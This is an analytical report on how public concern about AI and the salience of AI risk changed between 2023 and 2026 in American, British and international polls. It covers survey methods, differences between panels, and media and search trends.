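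But the 12-point fall between the AI Policy Institute's polls coincides with the move away from YouGov's panel, just as Rethink's rise coincides with the move away from Prolific. The wording may have varied as well. In 2026 the AI Policy Institute asked people to choose between excitement about the growth of AI and concern "about the risks", a phrase that was absent in January 2025 and could have encouraged people to choose concern. Answers to Pew's similar question, which it put to the same panel throughout, hardly changed over those years. The fall is therefore more likely to reflect, in part, the change in respondents than a shift in opinion that Pew missed.

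The June 2026 results by age are another reason for caution. In the AI Policy Institute's sample, 41% of voters aged 18 to 34 were more concerned than excited, compared with 73% of those aged 65 and over. In a Pew Research Center (2026) survey that began less than two weeks later, the figures were 55% for adults under 30 and 59% for those aged 65 and over. Neither Pew's middle answer nor the difference between likely voters and all adults explains why the age gap was 32 points in one survey and four in the other. Pew's earlier tests found that opt-in samples were least accurate for young adults.

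Other questions the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) asked in 2024 were about policy or events in the news. Seven Letter's *AI Polling Presentation February 2024* reports one from January in which 77% of voters wanted the government to do more to regulate AI and 23% wanted it to do less, but gives no figures for "about the same" or "not sure". In its March poll, reported in *Voters Favor Caution with Dual-Use AI*, AIPI asked whether people would believe a video of Taylor Swift insulting her fans. Such results may be useful to lawmakers drafting bills at the time, but they can't show whether people were more or less worried than in 2023.

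### Whether advocacy polls exaggerate concern

A group that wants stricter rules for AI has a reason to ask questions that produce alarming answers. Comparisons from 2023 give some support to the suspicion that such groups do this. Rethink Priorities estimated in June that 59% of adults agreed with the Center for AI Safety's sentence on extinction, while AIPI reported in July that 70% of voters did. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that 49% of respondents to the Sentience Institute's survey thought AI development was too fast, 30% thought the pace was fine and 19% were uncertain. A much larger share of respondents to AIPI's poll, 72%, preferred to slow development down.

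These are not fair tests of AIPI's honesty. Voters differ from adults as a whole, and Prolific's users may be less worried about AI than YouGov's. A person can also find the current pace of AI development acceptable and still prefer a slower one if a pollster offers the choice.

On the question about concern and excitement, AIPI's results do not look inflated. Its figure for concern in July 2023 was 62%, ten points above Pew's from a few weeks later, but more than a third of Pew's respondents chose its middle answer. Among people who took a side, 84% were mainly concerned in Pew's survey, compared with 75% in AIPI's. In January 2025, AIPI's total was 50%, nearly the same as Pew's.

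Wording can also push answers up in surveys that advocates didn't run. When YouGov asked about a pause in AI development in April 2023, between 58% and 61% supported it, depending on the version of the question. Rethink Priorities found 51% support after telling respondents only that "some" technology leaders had signed the open letter and describing the view of others who disagreed. Rethink thought its more neutral wording might explain the difference. Although its funder had an interest in AI risk, Rethink had also reported a finding of little use to campaigners, that 72% of Americans worried little or not at all about AI.

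Answers to the AI Policy Institute's (AIPI) policy questions depend on the alternative offered. In June 2026, 57% of voters said they would ban local data centres if the other choice was data centres with no AI-specific rules, but only 38% would do so if the other choice came with safety rules. AIPI published both figures, and also reported that support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight wordings. A campaigner who quoted only the 57% or the 78% would misrepresent the survey's findings.

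A poll with slanted questions, like one with a biased panel, can still measure change if the slant stays constant. This is the usual defence of such polls, but it doesn't hold for AIPI's series. The slant depends on who answers as well as on the wording, and AIPI switched from YouGov to other web panels.

Slanted questions can also miss changes in opinion. A voter who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% in 2023 and 5% a year later would be much less afraid, but would still agree that AI "could" cause a catastrophe. If everyone's estimate fell like this, AIPI's 83% would not change. Questions with very high agreement also have little room to show a rise. In June 2026, 86% of likely voters agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, so even a sharp increase in alarm the next month could not raise the figure much.

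A fall in the number of undecided people can look like growing support for stricter rules. In January 2025 and June 2026, AIPI asked whether people would prefer a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's or no regulation of AI systems themselves. The share choosing the ban rose from 48% to 63%, while the share choosing no regulation barely changed, from 18% to 17%. The unsure share fell from 34% to 20%. Among those who made a choice, support for the ban rose only from 73% to 79%. Some of the undecided may have come to favour a ban. Alternatively, the later sample, in which AIPI gave less weight to people who failed attention checks, may have contained fewer people who chose "not sure" to get through the questions quickly.

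Keeping a question's wording constant doesn't stop a sponsor from choosing which results to display. In late 2026, AIPI's home page showed that 62% of people were concerned about AI and 21% were excited. AIPI's two later readings of concern were lower, at 50% and 56%, and it had published the more recent one five months earlier.

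## Whether Britain and other countries show the same pattern

British surveys show little change in opinion between 2023 and 2024. The share of Britons who thought AI brought more risks than benefits stayed at roughly a quarter, while Gallup's nearest American figure fell by nine points. By 2025 or 2026, opinion had become more negative in both countries. The British figures come from different pollsters and panels, so they help to show which American changes might be peculiar to one survey. Yearly Ipsos surveys in about 30 countries also show a sudden rise in nervousness between 2022 and 2023 and only small changes since.

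### The British government's tracker

The British government surveys the public about data and AI roughly once a year. CDEI's *Public attitudes to data and AI*, from the unit then called the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, covers 4,225 adults who answered online between 11 and 23 August 2023. DSIT's *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, covers 4,947 who answered in July and August 2024. In both years, the company Cint supplied the respondents from opt-in sources.

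The headline figures of the two reports are not comparable because, as a footnote explains, the government grouped the scores differently. Both surveys asked people to rate AI's impact on society from 0 to 10. In 2023 the government counted scores of 0–3 as negative and 8–10 as positive, which gave 25% negative and 14% positive. In 2024 it counted 0–4 as negative and 6–10 as positive, which gave 33% and 43%. Under the 2023 grouping, the negative share rose from 20% in the summer of 2022 to 25% in August 2023, so British opinion had become more negative by then, as American opinion had in Pew's surveys.

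Another question, which kept the same wording, asked whether AI would have a positive or negative impact on "job opportunities for people like you and your family". The share who answered negatively fell from 43% to 40%. With a design effect of 1.5, the margin of error for that change is about 2.5 points, so the fall is just outside it, though the unrounded change could be within it. The share who expected AI to be good for healthcare rose from 51% to 52%, and for education from 39% to 41%. Worry about AI in Britain therefore eased very slightly that year, if at all.

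Both surveys also asked people for the one word that best represented how they felt about AI. "Scary" came first each time, with 423 mentions in 2023 and 444 in 2024. Its share of usable answers rose from 12.3% to 13.8%. But the share of the sample giving a usable answer dropped from 82% to 65%, so as a share of everyone surveyed, "scary" fell from 10% to 9%. The direction of the change depends on whether people who gave no answer or an unusable one were as frightened as the rest. Mentions of "good" rose from 53 to 116, a clear increase by either measure, though the word was still rare.

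A CDEI question closer to the warnings of 2023 asked people to pick up to three of the greatest risks from AI, and 34% chose humans losing control of it, compared with 45% who chose job losses. DSIT added two options to the list in 2024, on personal data and energy use. Some people would pick these instead of the older options, so even a fall in the share choosing loss of control would be weak evidence that people feared it less.

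### Weighing risks against benefits

The Office for National Statistics (ONS) asks adults in Great Britain a question much like Gallup's: whether AI has more benefits than risks, more risks than benefits, or equal amounts of both. ONS picks respondents at random from people who took part in its earlier surveys. The first result comes from ONS (2023), and the later ones come from its bulletins covering August 2024 and June 2026.

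| Interviews | Respondents | More risks | Equal | More benefits | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 July–1 October 2023 | 12,511 | 28% | 43% | 14% | 16% |
| November 2023 | – | 26% | – | – | 12% |
| 10 April–30 June 2024 | 11,755 | 27% | 46% | 15% | 12% |
| 7 August–1 September 2024 | 2,254 | 25% | – | – | 10% |
| 3–28 June 2026 | 3,510 | 38% | 43% | 13% | 5% |

The two largest samples, from the summer of 2023 and the spring of 2024, differ by one point, with a margin of error of about 1.4 points. Even allowing for rounding, this rules out a fall of four points, which would be less than half the fall Gallup found. Among people who gave an opinion, the share seeing more risks fell from 33% to 31%, slightly more than the margin of error. Concern may therefore have declined a little, without showing in the full sample because fewer people answered "don't know".

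The first reading is less comparable with the others than it looks, because that autumn ONS changed the short description of AI it shows people before asking about it. The earlier version mentioned self-driving vehicles and facial recognition. The version used from November dropped the vehicles, added Alexa and Siri, and described facial recognition as software that can unlock a phone or identify visitors. The share who agreed that AI would benefit them rose from 32% in the summer to 38% in November. A six-point rise within a few weeks is more likely to come from the friendlier examples than from a change in opinion, although Britain also hosted its AI safety summit at the start of that month.

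ONS itself starts the series in November 2023. A later change to the description, made before August 2024, was trivial because it only dropped the name of one chatbot. Between those two months, the share of people seeing more risks than benefits went from 26% to 25%. If the November sample was about as large as the August one, the margin of error is around three points, so the figures show no clear fall, though they can't rule out a modest one.

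Ipsos asked a similar question of its British probability panel, surveying 5,098 people in September 2023 and 5,150 in March 2024. People said whether they saw AI as more of an opportunity or more of a risk for society, the economy, public services and themselves. Ipsos' *Public Trust in AI* (2024) found "no significant shifts" between the two surveys. The report gives only one set of percentages, apparently from the September survey, in which 39% saw AI as more of a risk to British society and 19% saw it as more of an opportunity.

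None of these three series has a reading from the spring of 2023, when Gallup recorded its high figure. If British worries also jumped that spring and then subsided, the August and September surveys could have missed most of the change. The three series do show that concern did not keep falling over the following year, when commentators were saying the public had moved on.

### The rise after 2024

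The change in Britain after 2024 was much larger than any change during that year. In the ONS series, the share of people who saw more risks than benefits in AI rose by 13 points between August 2024 and June 2026, more than four times the margin of error. Part of the rise came from people who previously had no opinion. Excluding "don't know" answers, the share still rose considerably, from 31% in the spring of 2024 to 40%.

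ONS did not ask the question in between, so the answers can't show when the rise happened, but its question about personal benefit helps. The share who disagreed that AI would benefit them rose from 14% in November 2023 to 17% in spring 2024, 20% in August 2025 and 27% in June 2026. ONS used the same description of AI in the last two surveys, so new examples can't explain the final increase. The share who agreed that AI would benefit them was 41% in ONS (2025), which ONS called broadly stable, and 36% the following June.

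Ipsos recorded part of the rise earlier. The figures in its *Attitudes to AI Wave 3* (2025), a survey of 3,727 people from 30 May to 4 June 2025, imply that 45% saw AI as a risk to society, six points more than in the earlier report. The shares who saw it as a risk to the economy and to public services also rose by six points, to 39% and 38%. All three increases are well outside the margin of error of about 2.5 points. The share who saw AI as a risk to themselves barely changed, from 29% to 31%.

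American surveys found the sharpest change among young adults, but British surveys did not. In June 2026 the ONS found no difference between age groups in the share who saw more risks than benefits, whereas Gallup's figure for Americans under 30 was eight points above its national average. Britons aged 16 to 29 were still the most likely to expect a personal benefit, at 47%, compared with 16% of those aged 70 and over. The younger group's figure was 54% in the spring of 2024, so they may have become somewhat less positive, though from a more favourable starting point.

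### The Ada Lovelace and Turing surveys

The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, have surveyed the public twice. They took a different approach, asking about particular uses of AI, because people may welcome it in a hospital and dislike it in a benefits office. The first survey, *How do people feel about AI?* (2023), covers more than 4,000 adults in Britain, questioned in November 2022. The second, *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), covers eight uses, six of them repeated from the first. According to NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, interviews for the second survey took place in November 2024 with members of a probability panel.

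The two surveys therefore span the whole period from the month of ChatGPT's release to the end of 2024. A rise between them could have happened entirely in early 2023 and been followed by a smaller fall during 2024. The press release, Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025), refers to "rising public concerns". Its main figure is that 72% of 3,513 people said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62%. The ten-point rise is far larger than sampling error would explain, but people can come to favour regulation because AI has become useful enough to matter, without being more worried about it.

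The results are at least some evidence against a general loss of interest in AI's risks by late 2024, when YouGov's US readings were lowest.

### The Ipsos AI Monitor

For most other countries, the longest yearly series is the Ipsos AI Monitor, which began in 2022. It asks whether people agree that "products and services using artificial intelligence make me nervous", and separately whether such products make them excited. People can agree with both, and Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) reports that many do.

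The same report says attitudes shifted suddenly between the 2022 and 2023 editions, which it links to ChatGPT, and changed little afterwards. By that account, nervousness roughly held between 2023 and 2024, in line with Pew's American result. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* (2025) reports that 53% of people across 30 countries were nervous and 52% were excited. In 2026, across 32 countries, 50% were nervous and 51% were excited, so the later rise in worry in Britain and America does not appear in the worldwide average.

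Small changes in these averages mean little. The 2024 edition questioned 23,685 people in 32 countries, or about 740 per country. Sampling error for an average over so many countries is only about a point, but the list of countries changes. If two of the 32 countries were 20 points less nervous than the average, dropping them would raise the average by 1.3 points even if nobody changed their mind. Reported figures can also differ for the same edition. Stanford HAI's *Public opinion* (2026), part of a yearly review of AI by a Stanford University institute, puts the nervous share in 2025 at 52% instead of 53%.

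Following one country avoids that problem but makes sampling error a concern again. With 740 people in each edition of the Monitor, the margin of error for a change between editions is about five points before weighting and about six after weighting. A four-point fall in the share of a country's people who are nervous would therefore be too small to distinguish from chance.

The Monitor also covers only people who are online, and in 2024 only those under 75. In countries where many people lack internet access, those who are online tend to be more urban and better educated than the rest of the population. Leaving out people who are offline can matter even in a rich country. In 2024, DSIT telephoned a small group of Britons who hardly use the internet, and 51% of them expected AI to affect them personally for the worse, compared with 29% of its online sample. The high enthusiasm Ipsos finds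 in parts of Southeast Asia may partly reflect its reliance on online respondents. The bias may also have changed over the years as internet access spread in poorer countries.

### Worry and net judgements outside America

The share of Americans who said AI does more harm than good fell sharply in 2024, while Pew's measure of concern hardly changed. British surveys show no such split. Answers to the two British questions comparing AI's risks with its benefits or opportunities changed about as little as Pew's measure, even though Britons were using AI more. The share who used a chatbot in their personal lives at least monthly rose from 34% to 40% between the government's two surveys.

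Answers to the two kinds of question also moved the same way in Britain afterwards. Between 2023 and 2026, more people in the ONS surveys came to think AI's risks outweighed its benefits, and more named particular harms. The share who thought AI could make it hard to tell whether news is fake rose from 68% to 81%, and the share who expected it to use their personal data without consent rose from 72% to 77%. Ipsos' *The British reserve* reports that, in the AI Monitor, the share of Britons who thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks fell from 46% in 2023 to 38% in 2026, when 62% said such products made them nervous.

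The gap between the two kinds of question is clearer worldwide. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that majorities in most countries thought AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks, even as nervousness grew.

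## How much people thought about AI, as distinct from how much it worried them

Most of the surveys so far measured how people felt about AI when asked. They can't show how often people think about it unprompted, which is what many commentators in 2024 were really describing. The evidence on this is thin. News coverage of AI grew enormously after ChatGPT, but the available counts do not compare coverage of catastrophic risk in 2023 and 2024. In small surveys that asked Americans to name likely causes of human extinction, slightly more people named AI in April 2024 than a year earlier, but the difference is within sampling error. AI still ranked low among the public's problems in 2025 and 2026, so its prominence in people's minds probably had little room to fall in 2024.

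### Why attention can fall while concern does not

In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" in American public life. At first only specialists care about a problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and many people are confident that society can fix it. Interest falls once they see what they would have to give up for a solution, because some people get discouraged, some find the subject too threatening to think about and others get bored. The problem then gets little attention for a long time, with occasional revivals. Downs thought the cycle was driven more by interest and boredom than by any change in the problem itself.

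The fatigue hypothesis resembles the stage of Downs's cycle at which public interest declines. AI is easy to fit into the cycle in hindsight, with the spring of 2023 as the alarm and September 2026 as a revival. Downs also expected an issue that had been through the cycle to keep more attention, on average, than one the public had never noticed. If AI risk followed this pattern, attention in 2024 should have been lower than in the spring of 2023 but higher than in 2022. Such a fall would not mean that people had become less worried, because Downs was describing attention.

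The news is the usual explanation for which issues people think about. During the 1968 presidential campaign, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw compared the issues that 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, thought most important with those that dominated the news they received. The two lists matched closely. The theory that grew out of this study, as summarised in *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024), is that the news strongly influences what people think about but has less influence on what they conclude.

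A close match could also mean that journalists follow voters. Bruinsma and colleagues cite Swedish research on cause and effect, which found that heavy news coverage made issues seem more important to the public over time. Coverage had no such effect for issues low on the media's agenda. If extinction from AI was low on that agenda in 2024, a modest drop in stories about it may not have changed how important it seemed to the public.

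Attention can also change how people answer questions about concern. In 1992 the political scientist John Zaller argued that most people answer pollsters with an opinion they form on the spot from whatever comes to mind, rather than one they already held. Someone who has heard both worrying and reassuring things about AI will probably remember the worrying ones after a week of stories about extinction, but after a quiet month may think first of the chatbot that helped them write a letter. If Zaller was right, a fall in attention could lower measured concern without persuading anyone that AI is safer.

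"Most important problem" questions have a different weakness. In Wlezien's model, which multiplies an issue's importance by its current severity, extinction scores low because it has not happened. Someone might rate extinction 5 for importance and 1 for current severity, for a product of 5, and rate the cost of living 3 on both, for a product of 9. That person would name the cost of living despite considering extinction the more important issue.

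### News coverage of AI in general

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, measured the surge in news coverage that 2024 supposedly reversed. They collected 5,846 articles mentioning AI from 18 popular English-language news sites, from the six months before ChatGPT's launch and the six months after. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842. They searched through Google, which may favour recent pages, so the true increase could be somewhat smaller.

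The share of articles with language about danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Multiplying these shares by the average number of AI articles a month gives about 50 such articles a month before the launch and 377 after it. Most of this increase therefore came from the growth in AI coverage as a whole.

The content of the coverage also changed. Two coders read 200 sentences with danger-related language from each half of the year. One found that the share presenting AI as the source of the danger rose from 35% to 64%, and the other found a rise from 31% to 67.5%. Many of the sentences were about fraud and other specific abuses, but the share about broad or unspecified threats roughly doubled. The study covers the rise in coverage up to 31 May 2023, the day after the statement on extinction, but not what happened afterward.

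Television coverage also grew at first. Stations began to broadcast stories about chatbots almost daily in early 2023, according to CJR, an American journalism review. *OpenAI Has Faded From Television News* (2024), by the GDELT Project, which monitors news around the world, reported that the company behind ChatGPT had "largely faded from television news" by April 2024. That decline was in coverage of one company, and stations may have been reporting on its competitors instead.

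The GDELT Project's *A computational mapping of global digital discourse on ChatGPT* summarises a study of 141,509 articles published in more than 100 languages in the two years after ChatGPT's launch. Coverage began with a burst of stories about a novelty and then became steady. The excitement had arguably passed, but ChatGPT was still regularly in the news.

Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, found that the share of Wall Street Journal articles containing at least one term for AI and one for risk or uncertainty rose from 0.31% in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025, with an especially sharp increase after 2022. A rise over ten years could still include a dip in 2024. The count is also broad, because an article about an AI company's profits would qualify if it mentioned fears of a recession. Shen sorted the articles into 18 topics and checked 20 leading articles from each.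 In four topics, no more than three of the 20 were about harm from AI.

*Emotional Tone and Foresight in Media Discourse on Artificial Intelligence (2018–2024)* (Paluch, 2026) analysed 14,752 articles from 14 American outlets. It found that their tone became slightly more negative over those years, but their language about the future became more positive. The sample includes only articles with the exact phrase "artificial intelligence", so it may miss many later stories that mention only ChatGPT or chatbots.

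None of this suggests that AI in general dropped out of the news in 2024, and Pew found that more Americans had heard a lot about AI that August than a year earlier.

### News coverage of catastrophic risk

Commentators in 2024 mostly meant only that talk of AI destroying humanity had died down. General counts of attention to AI would barely show such a change. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), a study of news stories about AI's harms, existential threats appeared in 9.0% of European articles, and no region emphasized them more. Societal risks appeared in 52.2%. If a newspaper published 1,000 articles about harm from AI in one year, including 90 about existential threats, and the next year published half as many about existential threats but the same number about other harms, its total would fall by only 4.5%.

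Other studies also suggest that extinction was a minor theme. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) examined online news from six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Socioeconomic and environmental risks were the most common category overall, while right-leaning American outlets wrote most about malicious uses of AI. The study covered only articles outside paywalls and compared countries and outlets, not years.

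Shen used a computer model to match the recurring topics in Wall Street Journal articles to seven kinds of AI risk. None of the topics matched the category for failures of AI systems, which includes the most severe risks. One headline in the sample was about a "Godfather of AI" who still feared human extinction, but such articles were too few, or too mixed up with other subjects, to form a topic of their own.

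Two counts of media coverage are closer to the subject but end before 2024. A blog post from the University of Nottingham reports more than 2,000 English-language news articles on AI and existential risk between 2005 and 2023, with a marked increase from around 2017. In Sweden, Bruinsma and colleagues found 318 newspaper opinion pieces and read the 74 that were actually about AI, the latest from October 2023. They saw a trend from 2022 towards concrete, short-term risks. This could mean that existential risk was becoming a smaller part of the Swedish debate before 2024, but 74 articles over more than a decade are too few to date a change precisely.

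Weiss-Blatt, a fierce critic of the warnings about AI, wrote in her Techdirt review of 2024 that "AI panic" spread further, with hundreds of organisations by then working on existential risk, before the backlash. If that is right, comparing 2023 and 2024 as whole years could miss a fall that began in the summer.

The claim that coverage of catastrophic risk fell in 2024 is plausible but unproven. Settling it would require counting articles about AI and extinction month by month in the same outlets, from before the pause letter to at least the end of 2024. Comparing that count with all articles about AI, and with everything the outlets published, would show whether the subject had lost ground to other AI stories or to other news.

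### Searches for AI

Search data are also an imperfect measure of how much people thought about AI. Sherwood News' *Have we passed peak AI?*, apparently from 2024, reported that American searches for "AI" had peaked in May and concluded that "normal people" were losing interest. But people who open ChatGPT directly no longer need to search for AI. Pew recorded growing use of ChatGPT, so a drop in searches could even mean that AI had become more familiar.

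Searches about AI extinction never became common enough to fall far. The Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public over AI's risks, found in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low despite the pause letter, the statement on extinction and Britain's AI safety summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

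These phrases may understate interest in the subject, because a frightened person is more likely to search for "will AI kill us". Google Trends also scales each chart to its highest point, so a rare phrase plotted with a popular one can look flat even if searches for it have doubled.

Searches also track news coverage. The GDELT Project's *ChatGPT In News Coverage & Search* found that coverage and searches followed nearly identical paths in the weeks after ChatGPT's launch. Falling searches for AI may therefore be a sign that journalists turned to other topics before the public did.

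### What Americans call the most important problem

As of September 2026, Gallup's published answers to its "most important problem" question had no separate category for AI. The closest category, "Advancement of computers/technology", drew 1% of respondents in three of the seven months from March to September and less than half a percent in the other four. In September, 30% named the government or poor leadership, 13% the cost of living and 10% immigration.

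It is unlikely that many more people named AI in 2023 or 2024, and a share of 1%, or ten people in a sample of 1,000, has almost no room to fall. Gallup's question can therefore show that few people had AI at the top of their minds, but not whether AI moved from tenth place to twentieth in people's thoughts during 2024. It may also miss some people who are thinking about AI. A designer who fears that software will replace her might say "unemployment", which 1% to 3% of respondents named in those months.

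Gallup's older figures do show that the economy took up more of people's attention in 2024. On average, 33% of Americans named an economic problem in 2023 and 36% in 2024. The share reached 44% that September, shortly before the presidential election, and fell back to 33% in November. Economic worries may have drawn attention away from AI, but so few people seem to have mentioned AI that the effect would be hard to see.

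### Naming AI as a cause of extinction

A narrower open question gives people more chance to mention AI. The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise awareness of existential risks, asks Americans to list three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years, with the most probable first. Otto, who reports the results for the Observatory, counts people as aware of the risk from AI if they name AI, robots or computers, but not if they say only "technology". The margins of error below assume simple random samples of 300.

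| Survey | Named AI | Number of people out of 300 | Change (points) | Margin of error for the change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | 21 | – | – |
| April 2023 | 12% | 36 | +5 | 4.7 |
| April 2024 | 15% | 45 | +3 | 5.5 |
| Latest survey | 24% | 72 | +9 | 6.3 |

The increase from 12% to 15% is a difference of nine respondents, well within the margin of error. The true change could have been anything from a fall of about two and a half points to a rise of eight and a half. These surveys therefore can't show that awareness grew between the two Aprils, but they make a large fall unlikely.

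The April 2023 survey came soon after the pause letter, when attention should have been unusually high. The next survey still found a figure eight points above the 7% of December 2022, with a margin of about five points. If the public had forgotten the subject within a year, the figure should have been closer to 7%, so this result contradicts the idea that awareness quickly returned to its level before the warnings. It doesn't show what happened in the second half of 2024, when several of the verdicts appeared.

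Otto concludes that awareness is "robustly rising", which is fair for the period as a whole, since the rise from 7% to 24% is three times its margin of error. Otto also calls the method rough, because some respondents contradict themselves or do not take the questions seriously. The Observatory recruits through Prolific, whose users were unusually familiar with AI in the Sentience Institute's comparison of panels, so the 24% is probably too high for Americans in general. The trend is more trustworthy because all four surveys used Prolific, although the people who sign up for it may have changed.

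Awareness also differs from concern. Someone may list AI third, after nuclear war and climate change, and still think the chance is tiny, while someone who is terrified of AI may think three other threats are more likely.

Rethink Priorities put nearly the same question to 1,452 British adults on Prolific between 31 July and 2 August 2024. After weighting the sample to match the population, it estimated that 9% of Britons would name AI. Climate change came first at 58%, followed by nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction at 42%, pandemics at 37% and cosmic events such as asteroids at 25%. Nobody seems to have repeated the survey, so it can't show a trend. The American figure from April was six points higher, but differences in weighting, coding and wording could explain part of the gap.

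People chose AI more often when a survey gave them a list of threats. When YouGov asked Britons in 2023 to choose up to three likely causes of extinction from a list, about 17% chose AI or robots, nearly twice the share who named it unprompted the following year. Climate change showed the opposite pattern, with 38% choosing it from the list and 58% naming it unprompted. Rethink Priorities noted that most people in its survey gave three answers, while YouGov's respondents seem to have picked about two each. Fewer answers per person should have lowered YouGov's figures for every threat, but its figure for AI was higher.

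Rethink Priorities suggested that the possibility may not occur to people until somebody mentions it, or that they may think of it but worry that it sounds silly. Only the first explanation is a case of low salience. In the second case, an open question would undercount people who already have AI in mind, and the count could rise just because the subject became more respectable. Some of the Observatory's increase since 2022 may have happened this way, after famous scientists said publicly that they feared extinction.

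Respondents could also name only a limited number of threats, so naming one left less room for others. Voters for the right-wing party Reform UK tended to name AI more often than other voters did, although the party's manifesto had not mentioned it. Rethink Priorities suggested that these voters had room for a less obvious threat because they were much less likely to name climate change. A change in worry about the climate could therefore raise or lower mentions of AI even if nobody thought differently about AI.

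### Whether warnings of extinction mobilise people

In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents considered AI a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health, unemployment and several others. Yet 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Many people were therefore worried about AI without ranking it high. The survey had no earlier round, so it can't show whether AI ranked higher in 2023.

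Trippenbach and colleagues argue that warnings of extinction have failed to raise AI's salience, and they give three psychological reasons. People avoid reminders of their own death. They underestimate exponential growth, so rapid AI self-improvement seems unrealistic to them. They also engage less with dangers unconnected to their own experience. The researchers therefore recommend that campaigners talk about threats to jobs and children, which people can easily picture.

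An October 2025 survey of 1,063 Americans tested 18 messages on six themes. In each of 15 questions, respondents chose the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs did best and those about children also did well, while those about existential risk did worst overall. Among people aged 18 to 24, existential risk ranked fourth of the six themes.

This kind of test shows only which messages people prefer. One theme would come last whether all 18 messages were moving or none persuaded anyone to act. Choosing a message in a survey is also much easier than writing to a politician. In the foundation's focus groups, people who cared deeply about jobs rarely connected the threat to their own work with political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. This is a problem for a strategy that relies on jobs to mobilise people.

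The British answers also cast doubt on the argument about death. Over two-fifths of people named weapons of mass destruction as a likely cause of extinction, so many can keep a deadly threat in mind. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that the nuclear danger was concrete, because people know the pictures of Hiroshima and many who campaigned against nuclear weapons in the 1950s and 1960s remembered the Second World War. By that reasoning, AI warnings are weak because they lack a vivid example, which an accident could provide.

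Otto is more hopeful than Trippenbach and colleagues about talking to the public about extinction. In the Observatory's surveys, people who are aware of the risk often support far-reaching measures such as a government-mandated pause, as do some people who are unaware of it. Awareness also more than tripled during the years when Trippenbach and colleagues say the warnings failed. These views conflict less than they seem to, because a warning can make people aware of a danger without making it a priority. Otto also accepts that a majority for rules aimed specifically at extinction is still unlikely.

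The main disagreement is about what happens once people are engaged. Trippenbach and colleagues expect worry about everyday harms to make AI a more important political issue and create demand for rules that reduce its risks more broadly. But voters who mobilise over jobs may be satisfied with retraining schemes and unemployment benefits, which would do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. Neither the message test nor the Observatory's surveys followed people long enough to show which outcome is more likely.

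### The rise in salience by 2026

Later polling suggests that AI has become more important to American voters. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reports on a survey by Blue Rose Research, Democratic strategist David Shor's polling firm. AI ranked 29th among 39 issues but had risen more than any other over the past year. It had overtaken guns, climate change and abortion.

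Concern about jobs seems to be a major reason for the rise. Nearly four in five respondents were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from job losses caused by AI. Almost 60% preferred helping workers who lose their jobs to AI over giving technology companies incentives to keep innovating. The poll fits Trippenbach and colleagues' claim that jobs attract public attention more effectively than extinction risk does, although the Observatory's latest figure suggests that awareness of extinction risk has grown too.

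AI can climb quickly in such a ranking and still be nearly absent from Gallup's results, because Gallup asks only for the top issue and 29th place is far from the top. In September 2026, 1% of Gallup's respondents still named technology. Interviews for that poll began on September 1, so they may have missed most of the reaction to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic.

The Blue Rose ranking compares AI's position with its position a year earlier, so it does not show whether salience dipped in 2024. AI may have fallen and then recovered, or it may have been rising from a low position all along.

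### Measuring concern and salience in one survey

A pollster could separate concern about AI from its salience by asking the same sample three kinds of question. An open question shows whether AI comes to mind, a forced ranking shows where it stands among other issues once people are reminded of it, and a prompted question shows how much it worries them. Repeating all three in the same words would let the pollster distinguish changes that a single question would mix together.

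| Open mentions of AI | Rank among problems | Prompted concern | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall | Steady | Steady | AI comes to mind less often but matters as much as before |
| Fall | Falls | Steady | Other problems have become more pressing |
| Steady | Steady | Falls | People think about AI as much but find it less worrying |
| Fall | Falls | Falls | Attention and concern have both declined, as the fatigue hypothesis predicts |

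For the ranking, the pollster could use maximum difference scaling, the method from the Seismic Foundation's message test, with problems in place of messages. A respondent might see war, housing costs, crime and AI, and choose the most and least important. Over many such sets, an issue's score is the number of times people chose it as most important minus the number of times they chose it as least important, all divided by the number of times it appeared. If AI appeared 3,000 times, and people chose it as most important 300 times and as least important 1,200 times, its score would be −0.30. If the counts a year later were 600 and 1,050, with the same number of appearances, the score would be −0.15.

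This method forces people to choose, so nobody can call everything "very important". But the scores are relative, which means AI's score would rise if a war ended and stay the same if people became equally more worried about every problem on the list. Researchers need the prompted question to detect changes like these.

The open question has to come before any mention of AI, followed by the ranking and then the prompted question. But people who have just ranked AI against war may answer an existing trend question, such as Pew's, differently. The pollster could therefore randomly give half the sample the full sequence and the other half the trend question in its usual place. Comparing the halves would also show how much the earlier questions change people's answers.

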